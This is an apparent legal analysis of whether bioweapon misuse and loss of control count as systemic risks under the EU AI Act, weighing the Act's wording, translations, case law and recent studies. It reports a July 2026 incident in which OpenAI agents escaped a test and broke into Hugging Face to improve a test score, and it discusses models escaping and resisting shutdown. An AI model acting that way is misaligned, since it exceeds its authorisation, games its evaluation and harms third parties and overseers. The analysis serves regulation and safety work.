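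*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that experts' views vary widely on how likely AI systems are to end up operating outside anyone's control. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary, such scenarios may occur if systems become able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown. The report, which came out in February, before the Hugging Face incident, also finds possible early signs in current systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda published in July, has a separate section on assessing loss-of-control risk. This shows that researchers take the question seriously, but it also suggests that they don't yet have good ways to answer it.

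For a provider arguing that loss of control is only hypothetical, the best starting point is *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025) by Samuel Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University. Carey contrasts systemic risks in finance, which were thoroughly documented in the 2008 crisis, with those of general-purpose AI models, which he calls "speculative, diffuse". He doubts that the science is advanced enough to say what the dangers are. He also cites the EU's rules on fishing nets, which aimed to spare small fish until experts began to question whether removing the large ones was weakening the stock. Carey objects that the law treats an unknown as if it were a category of risk, but he does not conclude that these models should go unregulated.

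A provider's lawyer could take this further. A catastrophe requires the model to escape, find enough computing power to keep running, avoid or survive attempts to shut it down, and then cause large-scale harm. If each step had a one-in-ten chance and the steps were independent, the chance of all four would be one in 10,000. Nobody has seen a model complete the whole sequence. In Pfizer, by contrast, doctors had already observed antibiotic resistance around the world, and scientists had evidence of how it might spread from animals. The July agents were also a poor example of a determined adversary. They got in each other's way and spent days attacking another company to improve a test result, though OpenAI later found that their efforts could not improve it.

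*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research centre, argues that systemic risks "are not abstract concepts" because the draft Code of Practice identified concrete scenarios, including loss of control. This argument is weak because a detailed scenario can still be conjecture. The study also describes the benchmarks for testing such dangers as still under development.

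A better answer is that the steps are not independent, because a model that can break out of one company's computers can use the same skill to break into others and run there. In July the agents held credentials for many of Hugging Face's systems, and the damage stayed small partly because they were looking for test answers. With the same access and a different task, they might have shut those systems down.

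The last step, from intrusion to serious harm, also has precedents outside AI. In 2017 the WannaCry worm, malicious software that spread by itself from computer to computer, disrupted hospitals across England even though it could not plan or adapt.

Developers may also lose the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI ended the July incident that way, which it could do because it controlled the model's weights. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, predicts that strong capabilities combined with weak control will probably lead to more significant incidents. METR's record supports taking such forecasts seriously. In the spring it judged small rogue deployments plausible, and by July hundreds of OpenAI's agents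 were attacking another company without OpenAI's knowledge.

For an escaped model that stays active for days or weeks and disrupts essential services, the argument for foreseeability is stronger than the argument against it. Each step in that scenario has either happened or has a close precedent, and the inference from one step to the next is modest. Permanent loss of control over a powerful model is harder to call foreseeable. METR found that the agents of early 2026 could not make a rogue deployment highly robust, which counts against foreseeability, at least for those models. The argument for it rests mostly on extrapolating from rapid progress. A court could reasonably call that extrapolation scientific, but it could also hesitate to do so.

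Loss of control may count as reasonably foreseeable even if its worst outcomes do not, because Article 3(65) does not require harm to be permanent or worldwide. If temporary but serious disruption is foreseeable, loss of control satisfies this part of the definition. A provider that must test whether its model can escape and resist shutdown will also learn something about the risk of permanent or worldwide harm.

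The disagreement among experts would not prevent the Commission from reaching this conclusion. In *Pfizer*, the judges allowed the EU institutions to depart from their own scientific committee's opinion if they gave reasons of at least the same scientific quality. The Commission could therefore side with the more worried researchers, but it would have to explain why their evidence was better. That would be easier now than when the Code of Practice was published in July 2025, because an agent has since escaped a test and attacked another company, in the Hugging Face incident. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the first documented case of its kind.

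It makes more sense to judge foreseeability before counting a provider's safeguards, because Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks. A provider might argue that its safeguards, such as the more isolated test environments and closer monitoring OpenAI has since introduced, make the harm unforeseeable. But then a company that successfully contained a dangerous model would no longer have a systemic risk to manage, and could stop containing it.

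## Are these risks "specific" to the most advanced models?

Even a foreseeable harm to public health is a systemic risk only if it is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". This requirement is hard to apply because people can misuse weaker models too. "Specific" could mean that only the most advanced models create the risk, or merely that the risk is related to their capabilities.

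### Three ways to read "specific"

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes three readings of "specific", which can be called the category, level and origin readings.

1. On the category reading, the kind of risk must be new. Help with bioterrorism would count only if older models gave no such help.
2. On the level reading, the kind of risk may be old, but the most advanced models must make it significantly greater than less advanced ones do.
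3. On the origin reading, the risk need only come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if ordinary models share them. Writing text or generating images would be enough.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broader law because they think less advanced models can also cause systemic harm. They still conclude that the level reading prevails, and their conclusion is more persuasive because it goes against their preference.

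The category reading would exclude almost every risk, including some of the Act's own examples. Recital 110 lists disinformation and harmful bias, which far weaker models already produce. The level reading fits the Act better because Article 3(2) defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, which can rise by degrees. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page states that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities", which also suggests the level reading.

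Hacker and colleagues argue against the origin reading. They point out that Article 51 measures high-impact capabilities by benchmarks and computing power, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation qualified. They also rely on paragraphs 34 and 35 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), under which a provider can show that its model presents no systemic risks by showing that it lacks high-impact capabilities, for instance with benchmark results.

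The two paragraphs are good evidence that the Commission considers high-impact capabilities necessary. They don't specify how much greater the risk must be, or which weaker models to compare it with. The Guidelines also paraphrase the definition loosely. Paragraph 5 describes systemic risks as specific to the most advanced *models*, whereas Article 3(65) ties them to *capabilities*, which several models can share.

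### The misuse case in numbers

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a deliberately started epidemic would kill 100,000 people. When only an older model is available, the chance that some group starts one in a given year is 1 in 10,000. An advanced model raises that chance to 1 in 1,000. The severity is the same, but the expected number of deaths rises from 10 a year to 100.

On the category reading, this risk is not systemic, even if the advanced model increases it a hundredfold, because the older model already contributed to it. On the level reading, a tenfold increase is easily enough to make the risk systemic. The risk is also systemic on the origin reading, because it comes from the advanced model's capabilities in biology.

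Now suppose that the older model had already raised the chance to 1 in 1,000. Expected deaths would remain at 100 a year, but only the origin reading would still treat the risk as systemic. Hacker and colleagues accept this consequence of the level reading, writing that a risk doesn't count if it is roughly the same in more and less advanced models, however high it is in absolute terms.

### How much models help novices

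In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). But answering questions is much easier than growing a virus. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) examines how far such tests are from estimating the actual danger.

The largest public trial took place in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

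Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 might have slightly hindered novices or more than doubled their chances, but a tenfold effect is very unlikely.

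Novices gained much more in a study that involved only computer work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The sample was small, and only ten people did the written and multiple-choice sets.

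One explanation for the difference is that laboratory work requires skill that no chatbot can pass on. Another is that the models gave bad advice, as Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* when they reviewed transcripts and notebooks from the laboratory trial. In one task, 60 people in the model group requested materials. By their last attempt, 27 of them were using the wrong pieces of DNA and four more the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Those 29 may have been better at laboratory work anyway, but bad advice evidently held back many of the others. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

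Their colleagues Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, are even more worried. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so an attacker's inexperience offers little protection.

Under the level reading, the legal question is how much more dangerous advanced models are than less advanced ones. Neither trial quite measures this, because both compare people who have a model with people who don't. The reanalysis comes closer because it compares models from 2025 and 2026. But it compares only the quality of their advice, and nobody has yet repeated the laboratory trial with the newer models.

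The difference between one leading model and the next may be small. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared OpenAI's latest flagship with earlier models and found mixed changes in biological capability, with no distinct step up. Freely downloadable models may not be far behind. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), an expert graded reports on a laboratory technique and gave 85% to two such models and 75% to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one question and one grader.

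Whether the misuse case passes the level reading therefore depends on which model the newest one is compared with. The newest model may add little to what the best model offered a few months earlier, but it probably adds a lot to what a model too weak to give reliable laboratory advice can offer. The weaker model is the better comparison because Article 3(65) ties the risk to a level of capability, not to the latest release. The test is how much lower the danger would be if nobody had access to models with high-impact capabilities.

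On that comparison, catastrophic misuse with biological weapons probably satisfies the specificity requirement. The case was weaker in July 2025, when the Code of Practice came out and the laboratory trial was still running. It is also weaker for chemical weapons, which neither trial tested. But the duty to assess "possible" risks applies even when the evidence is this limited.

### The control case

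Under the category reading, there is a stronger case that loss of control is specific to the most advanced models than that catastrophic misuse is. Early chatbots could already produce text about poisons, but they could not copy themselves to another company's computers and keep running there, so this kind of risk is new among general-purpose AI models. But the result depends on how broadly the category is defined. "Software that nobody can stop" would also include the Conficker worm, which appeared in 2008 and was never fully eradicated despite a coordinated effort. It would be odd for a company's legal duties to depend on how broadly someone defines a danger, which is another reason to reject the category reading.

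Loss of control also fits the level reading well. A model that loses track of a task after ten minutes has almost no chance of surviving outside its developer's systems, so the risk rises from nearly zero as models become more capable. METR found that the agents of early 2026 could start small rogue deployments but not make them highly robust, which suggests that ability was the limiting factor. Loss of control fits the origin reading too, because an escape draws on planning, hacking and tool use, all skills that advanced models have.

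A provider could object that the danger comes from misalignment, which is a propensity (something a model is inclined to do) rather than a capability (something it can do). The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that deals with systemic risk, lists the two separately. It classes the ability to evade human oversight as a capability and misalignment with human intent as a propensity. Weak models can be misaligned, and strong ones can behave well. Article 3(65) mentions only capabilities, so the provider would conclude that loss of control is not specific to them.

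Vanschoren gives this objection some support. He argues that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk, and that a model below the frontier can still have dangerous tendencies. He therefore proposes that regulators classify models by testing for both capability and harmful behaviour. But his proposal concerns which models to regulate, and he does not argue that loss of control falls outside the definition.

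The usual reply is that a tendency becomes dangerous only when a model is capable enough to act on it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a weak model and an advanced one each try to escape once in every million tasks. Over 100 million tasks, each makes 100 attempts. The weak model always fails, while the advanced one succeeds one time in ten and so escapes ten times. Since both models have the same tendency, the difference in risk comes entirely from capability.

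The misuse case supports this reply, because there too "specific to" doesn't have to mean "caused only by". A terrorist's malice is not a capability of the model, yet nobody argues that bioterrorism is therefore specific to terrorists rather than to what the model can do. Loss of control and misuse both require a motive and the means, and the advanced model supplies the means.

The reply is less secure if tendencies change as models improve. Suppose the weaker model tries to escape 100 times and succeeds once. The advanced model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, but it tries only ten times because its developer has trained it better. Each model then escapes once, so on the level reading the advanced model no longer stands out.

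The Commission could answer that such training is a safeguard. In paragraph 40 of the Guidelines, it refuses to accept mitigations as a reason to take a model off the list, since the model "still poses systemic risks" that the provider must keep managing. This reasoning suits a filter that the developer could remove better than it suits a model's character, because developers shape tendencies throughout training and there is no version of the finished model without that shaping to compare it with. A court would probably still be reluctant to let a company escape the duty to test for misalignment by asserting that its model is well aligned.

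"Autonomy" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a model is able to work for days without help, which is a capability, or that its developer allows it to, which isn't. The Code lists the capability to operate autonomously apart from the level of human oversight, which it treats as part of the model's circumstances. Recital 110 mentions "the level of autonomy of the model" among the factors that influence systemic risks, next to its access to tools. For loss of control, a developer's reckless decision to leave an agent unsupervised matters because of what the model can do, since a weak agent left unsupervised mostly fails at its task. This would answer a provider who argued that the decision isn't itself a high-impact capability.

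Some kinds of loss of control don't require advanced capabilities. A government might build so many services on a mediocre model that switching it off would stop pension payments for months. People would have lost the practical ability to shut the model down, which fits the Code's description of loss of control. The cause would be the government's dependence on the model, which could also develop with a simpler one. The reply about autonomy covers models that escape or resist shutdown, including the one in the control case, but it doesn't show that every loss of control is specific to high-impact capabilities.

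### When ordinary models catch up

The standard for high-impact capabilities rises as models improve, and the Commission confirms in paragraph 38 of the Guidelines that it has no fixed level in mind. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem". A model can lose its classification because a competitor has released a better one, even though its own dangers and uses haven't changed. If progress stalls, it becomes unclear which models count as the most advanced.

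A model doesn't automatically drop out of the regime when a better one appears. The presumption based on computing power continues to apply, whatever competitors release, until the Commission changes the threshold. If a provider objects, the Commission judges whether the model was among the most advanced at the time of notification.

It is harder to say whether a whole kind of risk can stop being systemic. Suppose that by 2028 ordinary models help with pathogens as much as the best models of 2026 did. If the best models of 2028 help even more, they still pose a greater risk than ordinary ones. But the help might level off, perhaps because equipment and materials have become the main obstacle. A court that compared the best models only with ordinary models of the same time would then find no difference, and the risk would no longer count as systemic even though far more people could cause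 an epidemic.

Under Article 3(64), which defines high-impact capabilities, a risk could still be specific to those capabilities even if ordinary models also pose it. The definition covers capabilities that "match" those of the most advanced models as well as capabilities that exceed them. If the best models have stopped improving at biology, an ordinary model that has caught up matches them in that respect. Its help with pathogens would still come from a high-impact capability, and more models would have that capability. This argument works only if capabilities are compared one skill at a time. If models are compared as a whole, the ordinary model falls short because it is worse at other things.

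The Code handles a similar problem by keeping the risk in scope but lightening some of the provider's commitments. A provider qualifies if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, which requires, among other conditions, that the new model score no higher on tests of general and dangerous capabilities. The provider must also know the existing model well and have no reasonable grounds to think that model's risks are unacceptable, so it can't justify releasing a dangerous model by comparing it to another dangerous one.

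### How few companies the drafters had in mind

The Commission appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to lead the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter. In a statement published with the chapter, they say they wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the rules on systemic risk. They base this assumption on the specificity requirement, which they call the core component of the definition of systemic risk.

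They worried that the threshold of 10^25 operations would soon cover far too many models, citing estimates of hundreds within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, give providers a quick way to contest the presumption, and consider criteria other than computing power. They also wanted it to declare that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to frontier capabilities.

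The statement would help the provider of a mid-range model, but it would help the companies in the two test cases much less because their models are among the most advanced. The same experts put both CBRN risks and loss of control on the Code's list, so they evidently considered both specific to the most advanced models. Their estimate of 5 to 15 companies is an assumption about how many the rules would reach, so it would be little help to a court interpreting Article 3(65).

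Recital 111 also makes it harder to focus only on frontier models. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", but a model can also count as presenting them because of its reach. An external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre considers risks that arise when many people use a model, such as the effects of its biases, whether or not its capabilities are at the frontier. This approach is a sensible way to decide which models deserve attention, but it is hard to reconcile with the definition, because on the level reading a bias that every popular model shares is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

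### ESM3, a specialist at the edge of the rules

ESM3 is a model that designs proteins. A user gives it part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and it fills in the rest. It comes in three sizes, and anyone can download a version of the smallest. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divide a biological attack into seven steps, from first intention to release. They judge that ESM3 could make four of these steps easier, including design and weaponisation, but acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and untested.

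Even so, they conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3, because it probably isn't a general-purpose AI model. Under Recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters and enough training data should count as general, and the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion. But under the Commission's Guidelines, a general-purpose model is normally one that took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text, whereas ESM3 generates proteins.

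Qureshi and colleagues also say that training the smallest version took about 10^24 operations, which would put it well above the Commission's figure. That number seems to be for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each unit of training data. By that rule, one pass through the data they cite would take only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations for the smallest version. The smallest version, which is the easiest to obtain, would then meet neither part of the Commission's test.

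The exclusion isn't final, because paragraph 20 of the Guidelines allows a model that fails the usual test to count as general-purpose if, exceptionally, it is general enough and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. It is unclear whether many tasks within protein science are distinct enough. If they are, the Commission could designate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk under Article 51(1)(b), as Qureshi and colleagues suggest. They point out that Annex XIII, which sets the criteria for such decisions, lists biological sequences as a type of input and output. They also want the Commission to revise the Guidelines.

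Whether the risk is specific would then depend on the same choice as for ordinary models that catch up, which is whether to compare models skill by skill or as a whole. ESM3 may well be better than the best chatbots at designing proteins, but it is far less capable overall, since it can't write an email or a line of code. The Guidelines seem to favour comparing models as a whole, because the Commission asks whether a model is among the most advanced and looks at its total training computation. The reference to biological sequences in Annex XIII supports comparing individual skills instead. If models are compared as a whole, a provider may have to assess a chatbot that explains how to design a dangerous protein, while the provider of a specialist model that designs it has no such duty.

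## Must the harm affect the Union market and spread along the value chain?

A provider arguing that Article 3(65) excludes catastrophic misuse and loss of control would find its best textual support in two phrases, "a significant impact on the Union market" and "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". Both come from the language of product regulation. Read strictly, they could exclude an attack that kills many people without disturbing trade, or a model's escape from human control that never affects a customer.

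### Two ways to parse the sentence

The definition refers to "a significant impact on the Union market due to their reach, or due to" negative effects on the protected interests. On one reading, both "due to" phrases explain the market impact. A systemic risk must then always affect the market, and harm to health or security matters because it is one way to cause that effect. On the other reading, the second "due to" introduces an alternative to market impact. Market impact would then matter only for risks that come from reach, and harm to a protected interest would be enough by itself.

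The English text on the European Commission's page gives the separate route some support, because it repeats "due to" and puts a comma before "or". This reading also makes more sense as policy, because a law meant to ensure a high level of protection for health should cover mass deaths even if they do not disrupt the market.

But the second "due to" must give the cause of something. If that isn't the market impact, it must be the risk, and a risk is not due to its own negative effects. To keep the separate route, a court would have to read "having a significant impact" into the text a second time, without "on the Union market", and one comma is weak support for doing so.

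### What the other languages add

The French version, published by the Council of the EU, has no comma at this point and uses "en raison de" (because of) only once, for both the reach and the negative effects. The Spanish version does the same. The German version repeats its word for "due to", but puts both causes before a single statement about considerable effects on the Union market. None of the three versions allows a risk to qualify as systemic through negative effects alone, without an impact on the Union market.

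The other languages are less united on two further points that the English leaves unclear.

| Version | What has the market impact? | What spreads along the value chain? |
|---|---|---|
| English | Unclear | Unclear |
| French | Unclear, because "ayant" (having) never changes its form | The risk, because "propagé" is masculine singular |
| German | The risk, because the verb is singular | The effects, because the verb is plural |
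| Spanish | The models or their capabilities, because the verb is plural | The risk, because the verb is singular |

When language versions differ, the Court of Justice looks to the purpose and general scheme of the law, as it held in Bouchereau (30/77, 1977). A court would very probably hold that a market impact is always necessary, because the French, German and Spanish versions all require one and the English can easily be read the same way. But the judges would have to choose between different readings of what must spread.

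The German and Spanish versions differ on whether the risk or the models must have the market impact, which also matters in practice. If the risk must have it, each danger needs its own effect on the market. If the models must have it, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users meets the condition through its reach, regardless of what it might do. Risks from pathogens and runaway agents would then pass this part of the test for any popular model.

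Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* discusses a paper by research fellow Theodoros Karathanasis, who finds a similar uncertainty. He argues that using "high-impact" and "significant impact" in the same sentence makes the definition unclear and repetitive. He concludes that the definition allows two interpretations, each with its own difficulties over where the risk comes from and how far it must affect the internal market.

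Karathanasis then tests the categories of risk in the Code of Practice against five factors: market impact, societal impact, both kinds of impact together, propagation, and dependence on context. The list resembles the separate route because it treats market and societal impact as separate factors, but it is a tool for sorting risks and doesn't provide an argument about grammar. He worries that providers will exploit the ambiguity by admitting that a danger is significant but denying that it is systemic.

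### What counts as the "Union market"?

The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Article 114 lets the EU harmonise national laws so that goods, services, people and capital can move freely in the internal market, but it does not give the EU a general power to regulate whatever is dangerous. In the Tobacco Advertising case (C-376/98, 2000), the Court of Justice annulled an EU ban on most tobacco advertising, partly because much of the ban did nothing to help trade between member states.

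Hacker and colleagues suggest that this legal basis, together with the Act's roots in product safety law, could explain a narrow reading of "Union market" in which only economic or commercial interests count. They prefer a wide reading. They argue that law creates the market and that fundamental rights are among the rules that constitute it, so an attack on those rights is also an attack on the market. They also point out that the Act aims to protect fundamental rights and regulates uses of AI far beyond commerce.

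The wide reading makes the condition almost redundant. If harm to a fundamental right is already an impact on the market, the words "on the Union market" add nothing to the list of protected interests. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge that the wording is not conclusive, because a provider or regulator still has to show a separate market impact. The neighbouring definitions don't support them either. Article 3(9) defines "placing on the market" as first making a system or model available "on the Union market", and there the phrase means the place where companies supply products.

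They may not need the wide reading as often as they think. When they apply the definition to large-scale discrimination, they observe that biased hiring tools match workers to the wrong jobs and that biased credit scoring keeps people from borrowing. For environmental damage, they cite work by the European Central Bank. These are ordinary economic effects that would also count under the narrow reading.

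Article 114 does not require the narrow reading, though. Recital 3, in the Official Journal text reproduced by the French Sénat, connects Article 114 with uniform protection of citizens' rights and of overriding reasons of public interest. The Court held in Österreichischer Rundfunk (C-465/00, 2003) that a law based on this power need not have an actual link with free movement in every situation it covers. The definition would therefore have been just as valid without a market condition. The Digital Services Act has the same legal basis and no such condition.

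That point helps a provider as much as the Commission, because if the legislators didn't need the market condition to make the Act lawful, they presumably meant it to have some effect. Hacker and colleagues want a future amendment to delete the condition and, until then, guidelines or a new recital to explain that it covers more than economic effects. Their proposal makes sense, but it suggests that the present text is unclear on this point.

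### Would mass casualties be enough?

An epidemic qualifies even under the narrow reading. In spring 2020, European governments responded to COVID-19 by closing borders that had been open for decades, and Germany banned the export of protective masks, even to other member states. These measures directly interfered with the free movement of people and goods. The EU's economy shrank by more than 5% that year.

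An attack with few victims can be expensive too. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians. Five people died, and according to an FBI document, the total damage was more than $1 billion, much of it from closing and cleaning contaminated buildings.

Chemical weapons are harder to classify. The 2016 bombings of Brussels airport and a metro station killed 32 people and closed the airport to passengers for twelve days. A nerve agent might do similar damage. Whether that is "significant" for a market of some 450 million people is debatable, and the Act sets no threshold. It also doesn't require harm in several countries. The legislators could have included such a requirement, since their definition of "widespread infringement" in Article 3(61) depends on how many member states are affected.

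Article 3(65) is about risk, which under Article 3(2) includes the severity of the harm. A provider therefore has to consider the range of attacks its model could support, not just the smallest, such as a gas attack in one city that might leave the Union market much as it was. It also can't rely on the attack happening somewhere like Tokyo, where it would barely affect European trade, because nobody knows beforehand which city a user has in mind.

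Only some loss-of-control outcomes would meet the market condition. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from an update to Ukrainian accounting software and stopped work at port terminals of the shipping company Maersk, including in Rotterdam. A White House assessment put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. An escaped model that caused comparable disruption would meet the condition on the narrow reading, but one that only occupied a few rented servers would fail it even on the wide reading.

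The quiet takeover of tax and benefit offices is an intermediate case. Payments continue and borders stay open. But if the model applies tax rules that no parliament approved, some companies will pay less tax than their competitors, an economic effect of the kind that EU state aid law exists to prevent. How significant the effect is depends on the amounts involved. On the wide reading, there is no need to measure them, because public institutions that can no longer enforce the law are a defect in the market's legal foundations.

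So the market condition probably does apply in every case, but it excludes less than it seems to. Catastrophes are rarely good for business.

### What has to spread?

The propagation requirement gives a provider stronger grounds to argue that a risk isn't systemic. The Act doesn't define "value chain", but Article 25, on responsibilities "along the AI value chain", covers companies that make, import, distribute or use AI systems and those that supply their components. Hacker and colleagues describe the spread in Article 3(65) as "vertical", from a model down into the services and applications built on it, in contrast to the "horizontal" spread of content among users of an online platform.

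A virus or an escaped AI agent need not spread along the value chain. A virus passes from person to person, and an agent might move from one company's computers to another's without anyone selling or installing it.

The answer depends on what has to spread along the value chain. If it is the harmful effects, they must pass down the chain of companies and users. If it is the risk, it is enough that products built on the model carry the same danger, even if the harm then occurs in only one of them. A third possibility is the capability, such as skill in biology. The grammar of the French and Spanish texts rules this out, and it would usually give the same answer as the risk. The answers can differ when a company uses an advanced model for a chatbot that can discuss only invoices, because the model still has the biological skill but most of the danger is gone.

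The German text supports the effects reading, but that reading would leave almost no serious harm within the definition, because hardly any travels down the AI value chain. Disinformation spreads among readers and malware among machines. When a biased model leads ten banks to refuse loans unfairly, the model carries the same risk to all ten, but the harm at one bank doesn't spread to the next. A court looking at the general scheme of the Act would therefore have good reason to prefer the French and Spanish versions.

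The German text may not help a provider much. It refers to effects on the Union market that can spread across the entire value chain. If "value chain" means supply chains throughout the economy, an epidemic easily qualifies, as the car and computer chip shortages of 2021 suggest. But the Act uses the term elsewhere for the AI value chain, so this broader meaning is doubtful.

A provider could object that the risk reading makes the requirement redundant. The definition in Article 3(63) already requires that a general-purpose AI model can become part of a variety of other products. If a risk spreads to every product that includes the model, every risk from such a model would seem to meet the requirement.

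The requirement that a risk can spread along the value chain excludes a few risks. Suppose a hospital connects a model to its drug pumps and makes a mistake in its own software, so that some patients receive the wrong dose. That danger exists only in the hospital's product, and other companies that use the model don't inherit it. The requirement therefore separates dangers that belong to the model from those that one customer creates, which suits a duty that falls on the model's maker. The words "at scale" exclude more, such as a flaw that appears only in a rarely used plug-in.

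### One attacker, and a model anyone can download

In the misuse case, the model's provider is the only company involved, so it could argue that nothing has propagated across any value chain.

The definition of systemic risk requires a risk that can spread across the value chain, but it doesn't require the person who causes the harm to have a formal role in that chain. An attacker may not have one. Article 3(4) excludes people who use an AI system for a "personal non-professional activity" from the definition of "deployer", the Act's term for those who use AI systems under their own authority, and this exclusion would normally cover someone making a virus in a garage. One could object that such an attacker is outside the value chain, but that objection concerns only the last link.

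The provider wins on the effects reading, unless the court takes "value chain" to mean the wider economy. It loses on the risk reading, because the single attack is just one way for the danger to materialise. Suppose, using invented figures, that the developer's own chatbot creates a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that someone starts an epidemic. Other companies build 50 products on the same model, and each adds a chance of 1 in 100,000. Together these products add 5 in 10,000, bringing the total to 6 in 10,000. Each attack would still involve one group and one product, but most of the risk would come from other companies' products further down the chain.

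The figures also show how a provider could successfully argue that its model does not meet the value-chain condition. If it sells the model only through its own chatbot and lets nobody build on it, the risk may have little to spread through. However, the definition requires only that the risk "can be propagated", and the provider could later decide to open the model to other developers.

A model with open weights satisfies the risk reading most easily, because anyone can download it, adapt it, remove its safeguards and publish the result for others to build on. The legislators seem to have had this spread in mind, since Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-source models from some documentation duties unless the models have systemic risk.

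Models with open weights also pass on their weaknesses. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, warns that Europe depends on open-source AI over which it has little influence, and that Chinese models come with weaker safeguards. It cites tests by the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found DeepSeek's R1 model highly susceptible to jailbreaking, meaning prompts that bypass a model's safety rules. A European start-up that builds on such a model inherits that weakness unless it adds its own protection. Even with open weights, the effects reading would not cover a deliberate epidemic, because the virus would spread the same way however many times the model had been downloaded.

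### A model that never leaves its developer

If the developer in the control case also sells its model, the risk can spread along the value chain in the usual way, because the same model might also escape when a customer gives it tools and a long task. If the model stays in-house, the value chain consists only of the developer, since there are no customers and no companies building on the model.

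The risk might still spread in two ways. The agent may pass on its flaws by writing code for products that the developer sells, or by helping to train and test the developer's next models. This fits the propagation requirement fairly well. The agent may also escape into another company that is part of the chain. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, from which developers everywhere download models. An agent with other aims could tamper with files that thousands of products rely on. Whether this counts is less certain, because breaking into a supplier is an unusual way for a risk to spread along a value chain.

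It is also unclear whether the Act applies to in-house models at all. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) addresses this question because, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the July incident. Andrš argues that the Act may cover models that their developers never release, and that companies cannot assume otherwise. The question is especially important for AI that builds its own successors, because that work often happens entirely inside a company.

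Article 2(1)(a) is the obstacle because it applies the Act to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. A developer that uses a model internally could argue that it has put something into service without placing anything on the market.

Pistillo (2025) gives the fullest answer in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour. Pistillo points out that developers rarely use a model on its own, because it needs software tools, permissions and some way to act before it is useful. The model and these additions together make up an AI system, so under recital 97, the model counts as placed on the market once that system is in service. This argument fits loss of control well, because a model without tools or network access has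 no obvious way to escape.

Pistillo adds that the opposite result would be perverse, because the Act would then cover a company's in-house systems containing weak, specialised models but exempt those containing its most powerful ones.

A bolder argument relies on Article 3(10), which refers to supply for use "in the course of a commercial activity". The EU's deforestation regulation defines similar words to include use in a trader's own business. If that definition applies here, internal use is enough without recital 97. Pistillo concedes that this would erase most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service, which is a good reason not to rely on the argument. The Commission's Guidelines take a middle position. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the Guidelines treat a model as placed on the market when its maker uses it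 in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

This argument's weak point is its heavy reliance on a recital. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Pistillo rejects a broad research exemption that recital 109 seems to offer, because under settled case law a recital cannot depart from the articles. A provider could use the same rule against recital 97. Article 3(9) requires a model to be available "on the Union market", which an agent that runs only in California is not. Pistillo could answer that recital 97 explains the definition without departing from it. That answer is reasonable if the developer's European staff use the agent or if the agent does essential work on products sold in the EU, but much weaker otherwise.

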